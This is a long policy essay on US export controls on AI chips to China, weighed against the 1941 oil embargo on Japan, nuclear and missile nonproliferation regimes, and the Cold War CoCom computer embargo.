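Trade gives two countries a reason not to fight, but the evidence on whether it prevents war is mixed. John Oneal and Bruce Russett compared pairs of countries from 1950 to 1985 and found that those with closer trade ties fought less. Katherine Barbieri found that, from 1870 to 1938, closely tied pairs had more military disputes. Pham and Scholten's own research, reported in *The Chain of Peace* (2026), found that what countries trade now matters more than how much. They think trade deters war mainly when it involves goods that a country can neither replace nor capture.

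The political scientist Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile these findings. According to his trade-expectations theory, dependence on trade keeps a country peaceful while its leaders expect access to continue, but makes the country dangerous once they expect to lose that access.

Dependence on trade can discourage war when a country's leaders expect access to continue, and encourage it when they expect to be cut off. Suppose continued trade is worth *T* to a country, being cut off would harm it by *L*, and its leaders think access will continue with probability *p*. Peace is worth *pT* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Let *T* and *L* both be 10 for a dependent country and 2 for a nearly self-sufficient one, and let war be worth −4 to either. If *p* is 90%, peace is worth 8 to the dependent country and 1.6 to the other, so the dependent country has more to lose by fighting. If *p* falls to 20%, peace is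 worth −6 and −1.2, and only the dependent country prefers war.

Chip controls make China less confident that it can keep buying foreign chips. They also push China to make its own, which reduces both what it gains from the trade and what it would lose if cut off. Self-sufficiency would therefore remove one of China's reasons to keep the peace and one of its reasons to fight. On this theory, the danger is greatest while China still needs foreign chips but no longer expects to get them.

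Power-transition theorists look at relative strength instead. They think war is most likely when a rising country catches up with the dominant one. If they are right, slowing China down could postpone the danger. Others think war is more likely when a country expects to be weaker later and so prefers to fight now. China's armed forces have been gaining on America's for decades, which gives Beijing a reason to wait. If its leaders decided that American AI was about to reverse that trend, they would have an incentive to fight before that happened.

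### What China would lose by attacking Taiwan

People often say that Taiwan has a "silicon shield", meaning that China won't attack because it needs the chips made there. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan strengthen this deterrent by threatening to destroy its own chipmaking machines if China invaded. McKinney revisits the idea in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024). The American think tank CFR considers the threat unnecessary, because the United States could make the factories useless to China by stopping American companies from servicing them. Taiwan's National Security Bureau has said much the same about machines from ASML, according to Tom's Hardware.

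China therefore has little to gain by capturing the factories, but it could still lose the chips they supply, which is a deterrent to war. Pham and Scholten argue that the controls weaken this deterrent, since a country that has already had to replace foreign suppliers loses less by going to war. They prefer narrow controls with clear conditions for lifting them. They concede that their argument assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who thought the next few years were by far the most dangerous might reasonably prefer a technological edge now.

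China would still lose a good deal in a war over Taiwan. The controls cover only the most advanced chips, and Chinese manufacturers still buy many ordinary ones from Taiwan. Even in AI, roughly two thirds of the computing power available to Chinese developers comes from foreign chips, including rented and smuggled ones, and most of these chips are made in Taiwan. Because the controls of 2022 to 2026 have been leaky, Chinese AI companies still depend on Taiwan's factories, and strict enforcement would remove much of that dependence.

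It is less clear how much China's dependence on Taiwanese chips influences Beijing. In a separate analysis, CFR accepts that this dependence means China would lose more by using force, but thinks Beijing cares more about keeping eventual unification possible. If so, the dependence never did much to deter an attack, and reducing it changes the risk of war only slightly.

### Taiwan as a target

China might also attack to deprive the United States of chips. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) points out that American AI depends on chips from Taiwan too. A blockade, or a war that stopped production, would slow American developers, and the more China had learned to do without those chips, the more the damage would fall on the United States alone. Making the factories useless to an invader would not protect against an attack meant to stop production.

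This opportunity may not last. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, but in 2025 chips made there still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Beijing might therefore see a reason to act before then. Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027, and both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028.

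Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think politics will matter more than chips in any Chinese decision about Taiwan. They don't predict an attack, and they list several reasons for Xi to hold back, including a fragile economy, corruption scandals in the armed forces and the possibility that he thinks talk of AGI is overblown. They worry mainly about what would happen if Chinese leaders came to believe they were falling behind for good. Chinese leaders have little reason to believe that today, but would have much more if American laboratories automated most of their research and kept the results to themselves.

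The controls only partly cause this danger. Even without them, American companies would be well ahead in computing power and would depend on Taiwan for it. But Chinese companies would then depend on Taiwan too, so stopping production there would hurt both countries.

### Effects on the armed forces

Supporters of the controls hope weaker military AI will make Chinese commanders less confident of winning, which would reduce the risk of war. The effect is probably modest, because many military systems need far less computing power than a frontier model, and a delay of a few months is short compared with the years it takes to equip and train an army.

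The controls could, however, make nuclear war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI may help a country find its enemy's missiles and submarines, or disable the systems that command them. A government that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has reason to keep them ready to launch at short notice and to treat ambiguous warnings as real. If the controls helped the United States get such AI well before China, Chinese forces would be weaker but also more nervous. Even a false belief that the Americans could find every missile might make them nervous.

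### The oil embargo of 1941

The American oil embargo against Japan is the classic warning about cutting off a rival. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), Japan imported about 90% of its oil, and 75% to 80% of those imports came from the United States. The United States responded to Japan's war in China, which began in 1937, by gradually restricting trade. It banned sales of high-octane aviation fuel in July 1940 and of all scrap iron that September, but still allowed sales of other oil.

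Morton recounts in *Japan's Decision for War* that on 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders decided to push into Southeast Asia even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Later that month Japanese troops entered southern Indochina. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, against the advice of the head of the navy. Britain and the Dutch also froze Japanese assets.

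Roosevelt doesn't seem to have wanted a complete embargo. He described the freeze as a noose around Japan's neck that he would "jerk" now and then, and feared that stopping all oil would provoke an attack on the Dutch East Indies, which produced oil. *Embargo on Oil*, a newspaper report from early August, describes an order that banned exports of motor and aviation fuel but allowed exports of other petroleum products in pre-war quantities. In practice Japan got nothing, because officials led by Dean Acheson at the State Department refused every licence and currency permit. Roosevelt found out in August and let the decision stand.

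Some officials misjudged how Japan would react. According to a State Department memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely, for the time being, to respond to an oil embargo by moving against the Dutch East Indies. Acheson thought any rational Japanese would expect an attack on the United States to end in disaster.

Japan's stocks would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use. Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half, but he doubted that it could win in that time. He advised leaving the alliance with Germany and settling with Washington. The head of the planning board expected the blockade to make Japan collapse within two years and wanted a decision at once. On 6 September the leaders agreed to be ready for war by the end of October while negotiations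 continued. Prime Minister Konoye resigned in mid-October, after his war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to withdraw troops from China to get an agreement. Tojo succeeded him and warned in November that Japan would be a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. The fleet sailed for Pearl Harbor on 26 November and attacked on 7 December.

Historians disagree about who was responsible for the total US embargo on Japan. *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안, 2024) contrasts two standard accounts. Irvine Anderson blamed a "bureaucratic tangle" that nobody intended, while Jonathan Utley held Acheson personally responsible.

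They also disagree about how much the embargo mattered. Record thinks it provoked Japan, partly because Washington would restore trade only if Japan left both China and Indochina, which amounted to giving up its empire. But Record also calls Japanese aggression the root cause and thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. An article in the US National Archives' Prologue Magazine argues that Roosevelt did not push Japan into war and that Tokyo's commanders already wanted to seize Southeast Asia's resources. The decision of 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, supports that view. The embargo limited how long Japan could wait to pursue aims it probably already had.

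### How far chips resemble oil

The chip controls resemble the 1941 American oil embargo on Japan in some ways. In both cases the United States restricted something its rival badly needed and tightened the restrictions in steps, and the rival's leaders feared permanent inferiority. American officials in 1941 were also too sure of what a rational opponent would do, and today's officials could make the same mistake. But AI chips differ from oil in ways that mostly make war less likely.

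| | Japan and oil, 1941 | China and AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing stocks | Gone in about two years | Chips keep working for years |
| Other sources without war | Very few | Chinese factories, rented and smuggled chips |
| What conquest would bring | Oil fields in the Dutch East Indies | Factories that can't run without foreign support |
| Cost of waiting | Ships and aircraft without fuel | AI models that arrive some months later |
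| American terms for lifting the restrictions | Leave China and Indochina | None stated |

The best evidence against the comparison with Japan is that China has kept out many of the H200 chips that the United States was willing to sell. Japan's leaders would not have turned away American oil. In terms of Copeland's theory, being cut off harms China far less than it harmed Japan.

The last row of the table is less reassuring. Japan knew what it would have to do to get its oil back, even if it found the terms unacceptable. China has no list of conditions for ending the controls, so its leaders may assume that no concession would end them. China's situation would also become more like Japan's if armed forces came to need advanced AI as much as they need fuel.

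### Retaliation over rare earths

China has retaliated mainly by restricting minerals. In April 2025, after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including some used in the magnets of electric cars and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These first restrictions responded to tariffs, so they are weak evidence about the effect of chip controls.

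The two disputes soon merged. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* presents an account by Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing. On 13 May, a day after the two governments announced a tariff truce, the Commerce Department issued its warning about using Huawei's AI chips. By the end of the month, Washington had also told the main makers of chip design software to stop serving Chinese customers, reportedly because China was slow to resume rare-earth exports. In June, American negotiators in London agreed to lift some of their restrictions. Cui thinks this was probably the first time Washington had bargained with China over export controls, which it had always treated as a national security matter.

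On 29 September BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, which by Cui's account added thousands of Chinese companies. Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth controls. They covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology and had a similar 50% ownership rule. American officials called this an escalation, while Cui called it reciprocity. China had copied the form of the American rules quite closely. But China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, so its version threatened factories in many countries that had no part in the dispute.

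Both governments backed down within weeks. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Kharon, said this was in return for China's suspension of the October controls. China also agreed to end investigations of American chip companies, according to Lowenkron (2025). In November 2026 both sides extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) report. The licensing system of April 2025 remains in force.

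This episode suggests that export controls can set off rapid escalation, but also that each country can hurt the other's economy enough to make both stop. It stayed a trade dispute. It may have made Beijing less desperate by showing that American controls are negotiable. Both governments may also have learned that threats work, which would make the next dispute more dangerous.

China's response to the November 2026 rule on rented chips has been mild so far. It threatened countermeasures. But five days after the rule took effect, it extended until 27 January 2027 the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that a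 ban on sales to American military users remains in place.

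## Did denying nuclear and missile technology make the world safer?

Governments have withheld nuclear and missile technology from other countries since the 1940s. This record is much longer than that of the oil embargo on Japan, which ended in war within five months. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people once feared, but several that most wanted them still got them.

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were six, or seven counting India, which had tested a device it called peaceful. Today there are nine. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) counts ten countries that have ever acquired the bomb, including South Africa, which gave it up.

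The gap between Kennedy's numbers and the real ones doesn't show that export controls worked. He was describing what might happen "unless we are successful", and governments then tried many things at once, including alliances, treaties, threats and limits on trade.

### How the regimes work

At first, the United States shared no nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred officials and scientists from giving other countries information on how to make bombs or fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in them. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had helped with the wartime bomb project. In 1953 President Eisenhower reversed this policy with a programme called Atoms for Peace, under which the United States began to declassify and export civil nuclear technology. Stewart (2025) recounts in *Finally a functional regime* that one of the first big transfers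 was a research reactor Canada supplied to India without any inspections. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

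The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in 1975 in response to India's nuclear test. Its members agree on a list of goods that they will export only if the IAEA can inspect how the buyer uses them. They take special care over two technologies that can make material for either reactors or bombs. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and *reprocessing* extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The group is not based on a treaty, and each government issues its own licences. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists 48 members and says that they now normally require buyers to allow inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

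Seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. By default, members refuse to export any rocket able to carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. The regime has no inspectors, and space programmes complicate its rules because satellite launchers are very similar to long-range missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* credits the regime with restraining Western exporters, but argues that stricter enforcement would mostly raise the profits of sellers outside it, in Russia, North Korea and China.

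Developing countries have long complained that suppliers' export controls break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of help with civil nuclear technology. China has taken up the complaint at the United Nations, although it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute, the General Assembly adopted China's resolutions on access to technology for peaceful uses in 2021, 2022 and 2024, with growing support.

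### What the statistics show

If denial works, countries that receive help should get the bomb more often than similar countries that don't. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) tested this with data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Kroenig counted only *sensitive* help, meaning help with building a bomb, help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or a significant amount of weapons-grade material. Twelve countries received it. After accounting for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, Kroenig found that such help made a country about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year, and more than four times as likely among countries already trying to build one.

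The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Only nine countries acquired the bomb in those years, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Given Kroenig's margins of error, the true multiple among countries already trying could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 17. Suppliers also choose whom to help, as France had reasons to choose Israel, and determined countries look harder for a supplier. Kroenig compared recipients with similar countries that got no help and found an even larger effect, but this method can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how badly a government wanted the bomb. Eight of the twelve recipients, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt, are not known to have built a bomb.

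In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and concluded that countries that received civil help were more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced a military threat. This held even for help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. If Fuhrmann is right, the NPT's offer of civil technology undermines the treaty's aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

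By contrast, Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found little evidence that nuclear power programmes lead countries to seek weapons. From 1954 to 2000, the chance of starting a nuclear weapons programme was 0.51% a year in countries with a power reactor running or under construction, and 0.20% elsewhere. But countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. After Miller accounted for this, the remaining difference was small and could easily have been chance. Of the countries that sought the bomb after 1954, four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one.

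Miller argues that a civil nuclear programme makes a secret bomb technically easier but politically harder. It brings in inspectors and foreign engineers, and gives spies something to watch. It also gives a country more to lose, since its reactors may depend on imported fuel. Thirty-one countries ran power reactors when Miller wrote, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type, and eleven of those twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Iraq, North Korea and Israel all worked without a civil power programme, and American intelligence was slow to understand what they were doing. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq could get the bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier soon sold it a large reactor, but Iraq was by then turning to uranium enrichment, largely unnoticed.

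Weapons programmes are so rare that Miller's tests could have missed a modest effect. Still, the three studies count different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a reactor, so they got some training and technology without the dependence that Miller thinks restrains a government. On this evidence, the safest policy is to refuse to supply enrichment and reprocessing plants, but to sell reactors and fuel to buyers who accept inspection.

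Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that refusing to supply such plants still achieves much. Kemp studied the history of the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium, in about twenty countries. Nearly any state can now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled parts, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. Yet most countries that could build a bomb this way have not. Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that many of them value their economic and security ties with the United States and others more than a bomb.

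Gheorghe gives export controls more credit, arguing that they work when the great powers stop nuclear suppliers from competing. Seven countries got the bomb between 1945 and 1974, when suppliers competed freely. Two more got it from 1975 to 1990, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on limits, and only one from 1991 to 2014, when the United States was dominant. This fits the theory, but most of the countries with the strongest motives and the best scientists had already built bombs by 1974, so the pace would probably have slowed anyway.

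### Four countries that went ahead

We can learn little from averages about what happens when a determined country loses its supplier, the situation most like China's. The delays in this table are rough judgements because nobody can observe how fast each programme would have progressed with help.

| Country and technology | Help ended | Success | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, atomic bomb | 1946 | 1952 | A few years at most |
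| China, atomic bomb | 1959 to 1960 | 1964 | One to three years |
| Pakistan, atomic bomb | 1976 to 1978 | About 1990 | Several years |
| India, cryogenic rocket engine | 1993 | 2014 | More than ten years |

**Britain.** British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and kept most of what they knew when the 1946 Act cut off American help. The government already wanted a bomb, and being shut out strengthened the case for one. In October 1946, according to an official who was there, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told colleagues that Britain had to have it "whatever it costs". Ministers formally approved the project in January 1947. No international body inspected the resulting weapons plants. In 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress allowed the United States to share weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. Britain therefore regained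 American help by developing the weapons the Act was meant to keep from it. The danger was small because the two countries were close allies throughout.

**China.** From 1958 to 1960, the Soviet Union gave China key parts for an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, and trained Chinese technicians. But in June 1959 it refused to send a promised sample bomb, saying this could harm its talks with the West on a nuclear test ban, and in 1960 it withdrew its experts. Chinese leaders decided to carry on alone and named the project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. They allowed eight years to build a bomb, and it took just over five.

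China then spent two decades outside nearly every nuclear agreement. It denounced the 1963 test ban as a superpower monopoly, fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969, and joined the NPT only in 1992. Kroenig reports that it also gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design from 1981 to 1986. Continued Soviet help might have produced a Chinese bomb sooner, and it might not have made China more cooperative. But by withdrawing its help, Moscow gained very little time and lost whatever influence it had over how China used the weapon.

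Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later prime minister of Pakistan, may have sought Chinese help with a bomb as early as 1965. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Could Anything Be Done to Stop Them* reports that he hinted at this at his trial in 1977, but warns that he was not a reliable witness. Pakistan started a weapons programme in 1972. Canada stopped supplying Pakistan's power reactor in 1976, and in 1978 France, under American pressure, abandoned a contract to build the country a reprocessing plant.

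By then Pakistan was also working on enrichment. The engineer A. Q. Khan had worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, returned home with designs, and set up a network to buy parts across Europe. Stewart found that the British government knew about some of these purchases in 1976. The parts also had ordinary uses, so they were not on any control list. Governments could have agreed to add them through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it did not meet between 1978 and 1991. France would not agree to require inspections of all a buyer's facilities, and the other members preferred to stop meeting rather than work on what they could agree on. When governments tightened controls, Khan's suppliers shipped magnets, steel parts and electrical gear separately, and later moved manufacturing to countries such as Malaysia (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). The United States cut off aid in 1979 but restored it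 because it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

Pakistan's finished programme was harder to inspect than the one France would have supplied, because the French plant would have come with IAEA inspectors and Pakistan's enrichment plant has never had any. Denial was not the only cause, since Pakistan was already building centrifuges when France withdrew. The worst consequence came later, when Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Braun and Chyba argue that such new suppliers threaten the whole policy of denying technology, because established exporters can't control what their former targets sell.

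**India.** In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, from Russia, along with the technology to make them. The United States said the deal broke the missile regime's rules and imposed sanctions on both sides in 1992. Washington also offered Russia incentives to drop the technology transfer, including a part in the commercial launch market and the new space station. Russia dropped the transfer in 1993 and later sold India only finished engines.

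Every supplier held firm, and the delay was the longest of the four. But cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles, because crews have to load the extremely cold fuel shortly before launch. India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel, and India tested one with a range of about 5,000 kilometres in 2012, almost two years before its own cryogenic engine first flew successfully. Denial therefore held back India's satellite launches much more than its missiles. India started its own engine project in 1994 and continued it after a failed launch in 2010. The missile regime involves no inspections, so none could be lost. India joined the regime in 2016 and now applies the regime's export rules to others.

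### When denial reduced the danger

Denial worked better elsewhere. In the 1970s the United States stopped France from supplying South Korea and Taiwan with reprocessing plants, though Taiwan had already received some help. Both governments wanted a bomb mainly for security, and both depended on the United States for military protection, weapons and nuclear fuel, so it could offer to keep providing these if they gave up their weapons programs. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help, and both refused. Brazil and Argentina faced tighter controls in the late 1970s and 1980s, and by 1991 their new civilian governments had agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

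Three things seem to have helped denial work. Enough suppliers took part that the buyer could not go to another one. The country got something in return for going without the technology, such as an ally's protection or civil reactors. And its leaders were not yet so committed to the project that they would sacrifice almost anything for it. Leaders in Britain, China and Pakistan were already that committed, and they mostly learned from denial not to depend on foreigners.

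These cases cannot show which condition mattered most, because the conditions tend to occur together. A country that depends on an ally for protection has fewer suppliers willing to defy that ally. Commitment to building nuclear weapons is also a matter of degree. South Korea had a secret weapons programme when it gave up the French plant, but it valued the American alliance more than the programme.

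The delay was most useful when the political situation changed in the meantime. In Brazil and Argentina, military governments gave way to civilian ones that no longer wanted the same programmes. During Pakistan's delay, it was the United States whose priorities changed, and it became less willing to press Pakistan over its programme.

### How AI chips differ

On the supply side, denial should be easier with chips than with nuclear goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The five countries that matter most are the United States and four of its partners. For now, the chip controls therefore have the broad supplier support that was missing when Pakistan was buying centrifuge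 parts.

The other two conditions are mostly absent. China had committed to making its own chips years before the controls, and Washington has offered it nothing in return for accepting them. Belfield proposes making an offer through a treaty that would let any country import advanced chips if international inspectors certified that it regulated frontier AI properly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) similarly describes its own rules as a way to make civil trade possible. Belfield expects China to be left out at first, but thinks giving it a way to resume buying chips would be less hostile than a plain refusal.

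Chips also have many more civilian uses than enrichment plants. A country can run a modern economy without enriching uranium, and can import reactor fuel if it wants nuclear power, but it can't easily do without AI chips once its search engines, factories and hospital software come to rely on them. Being denied chips therefore harms a country more, which gives it a stronger reason to smuggle or replace them. Supplier countries also lose more, and their companies lobby harder for exceptions.

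A centrifuge from the 1960s can still make material for a bomb, but a ten-year-old AI chip is almost useless for frontier AI. Belfield concludes that countries could not get around a chip embargo for long by stockpiling. But governments also have to update their controls as chips improve. Issues in Science and Technology's *Export Control as National Security Policy* suggests that it takes at least two years to add an item to an internationally agreed control list, and Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year. Belfield also accepts that the proposal would lose much of its point if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for computing power.

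A delay may also matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country that gets the bomb ten years late can still deter an attack about as well as one that got it early. With AI, the danger may come from being first to reach a new level of ability, so even a one-year delay could make a large difference.

The largest difference is that the chip controls are aimed at the United States' main rival. From 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and, though rivals, worked together to keep the bomb from other countries. The chip controls are therefore more like the Soviet withdrawal of nuclear aid from China than like the NPT. They also rest on American law instead of a treaty that China has agreed to.

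Mallaby, who supported the chip controls in 2022, now thinks Washington may have focused on the wrong danger. He argues that it could have asked Beijing to help keep powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states, but could hardly do that while treating China as the target. McGuire, who had worked on the controls, answered that managing the technology jointly with China would have been far riskier than having a large American lead. He said Chinese officials see arms control as a tactic the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War.

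McGuire did recall one useful exception, in which Americans quietly cooperated with the Russians on electronic locks that stop an unauthorised person from setting off a nuclear weapon. They did this while the two countries were still aiming thousands of warheads at each other. Their broader cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons is weaker support for Mallaby's proposal than it first appears, because it began only after the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and the United States had given up hope of preventing that.

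## What did embargoes on computers, electronics and satellites achieve?

The Western embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc is a closer precedent for the chip controls than the nuclear regimes are. It too kept general-purpose machines from a nuclear-armed rival, and lasted more than thirty years. Soviet computing lagged well behind throughout, though central planning was probably a bigger cause than the embargo. It is much harder to say whether that lag made the Cold War less dangerous.

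### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. It started with seven members, had 15 by 1953, including West Germany and Japan, and eventually grew to 17. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes it as an informal club. No treaty bound the members, every decision had to be unanimous, and the committee had no power to punish anyone who ignored it.

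CoCom kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered civilian products with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. It grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958. In the 1970s it had about 150.

Each week the members also considered requests to sell a listed item as an exception. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up most of the 1977 total. Members turned down 31 of 1,087 requests that year, and the United States objected to 30 of the 31. This 3% refusal rate is almost no guide to how much trade the embargo prevented, because companies had little reason to apply for sales they expected the committee to reject.

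At first Washington could put pressure on its allies because it was paying for their recovery. In 1949 it gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. By 1955 the trade was larger than the aid. Under an American law, countries that sold banned goods could lose their aid, but the government never enforced this penalty.

America's allies increasingly wanted to sell computers to communist countries. According to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, Washington let Britain export its slower computers to the East to keep Britain in CoCom. Gong's *Computers for China* (2025) describes a similar dispute over sales to China. In 1968, Japan and Britain pressed for looser computer controls, while the American delegation said China should get no computers at all. By March 1975, the number of items on which CoCom members treated China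 more strictly than the Soviet Union had fallen from 42 to one, computers.

The worst quarrel came in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration tried to force British, French and West German companies to break contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European governments resisted and Washington backed down. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* quotes a 1984 memo in which the British computer maker ICL complained of American "technological imperialism". Members dissolved CoCom in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has much weaker powers.

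The most notorious breach involved submarine propellers. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for shaping them, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computer controls. Galeev and Sastry report in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that Norway's trade ministry recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, while Japan's recorded them as older models that CoCom did not restrict. The suppliers were still adjusting the software on site in 1984. Congress later banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. According to Galeev and Sastry, this was the only evasion of the controls that brought a strong American response. Better propellers make submarines quieter and harder to find, but Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived, and analysts still dispute how much difference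 the machines made.

### Why Soviet computing fell behind

The Soviet Union started close to the leaders in computing. In 1951 it became the first country in continental Europe to run an electronic computer that stored its own program, two years after Britain and one year after the United States. CoCom did not restrict computers until 1958.

Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, explains that Soviet planners had by then already made several choices that held them back. They favoured analog computers, which represent numbers as voltages and suit engineering calculations. Meanwhile, American companies, whose salesmen knew the customers, were discovering that digital machines could also handle payrolls, stock records and orders. Soviet planners saw no great need for such uses. The Soviet armed forces could have demanded far more computers, but Goodman thinks they decided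 not to. IBM built over 14,000 machines of one series between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of their most important model and its successor in about 15 years. Moscow also stopped most of its engineers from travelling, so they missed much they could have learned legally.

In 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to import and copy foreign computers, which Cappiello calls the "Make-or-Take" decision. It led to Ryad, a family of computers that the Soviet Union and its allies modelled on IBM's System/360. CIA analysts thought Moscow settled on the IBM design in 1969. Copying would save time and money, and Soviet users could run the many programs already written for IBM machines. But IBM had begun delivering the System/360 in 1965, and by the time the first Ryad machines appeared in the early 1970s it was selling the next generation. In CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*,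 analysts judged that the project was at least three years behind schedule.

Estimates of the overall Soviet lag changed little. *Time* put it at three to ten years, depending on the field, when Washington blocked the sale of a $13 million American computer. In the 1980s, a National Academies panel estimated in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* that the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind in most technology with both civilian and military uses, and was not catching up.

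This was despite an enormous Soviet effort to steal Western technology. In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave the French detailed documents about this effort. From 1976 to 1980, Soviet agencies reported meeting more than 3,500 requests from industry for Western equipment and documents, and export controls applied to about 70% of what they obtained. The agencies may have exaggerated to please their superiors. Smugglers also worked on a large scale. In 1983 the West German dealer Richard Mueller, who at one point had more than 75 front companies, tried to send the Soviet Union seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips. Swedish and West German officials seized much of the shipment, but some got through.

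The National Academies panel thought stealing a few advanced chips helped little, because engineers cannot tell from a chip how it was made. A few manufacturing machines could help much more. The panel also suspected that copying had widened the Soviet lag by tying industry to old Western designs. The Soviet system also wasted what it acquired. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, sometimes through competing intelligence agencies.

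The embargo probably caused the smaller part of the Soviet lag in computing. Soviet computing was falling behind before CoCom's restrictions could have had much effect, and in the 1960s the Soviet government did not try hard to get what it could have bought or learned. The embargo must have mattered more in the 1970s, when Soviet leaders wanted large numbers of foreign computers and could not get the best ones. Nobody can reliably estimate how many years of the lag it caused, because no comparable planned economy could buy computers freely.

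The two causes also reinforced each other. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a report on Soviet technology policy, argues that a country's ability to absorb, spread and improve on imported technology matters most in the long run. Soviet industry was bad at this, so each refused export hurt it more. Chinese AI developers are good at it, which is a reason to expect a similar embargo to cause a shorter lag.

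### Lead time as a goal

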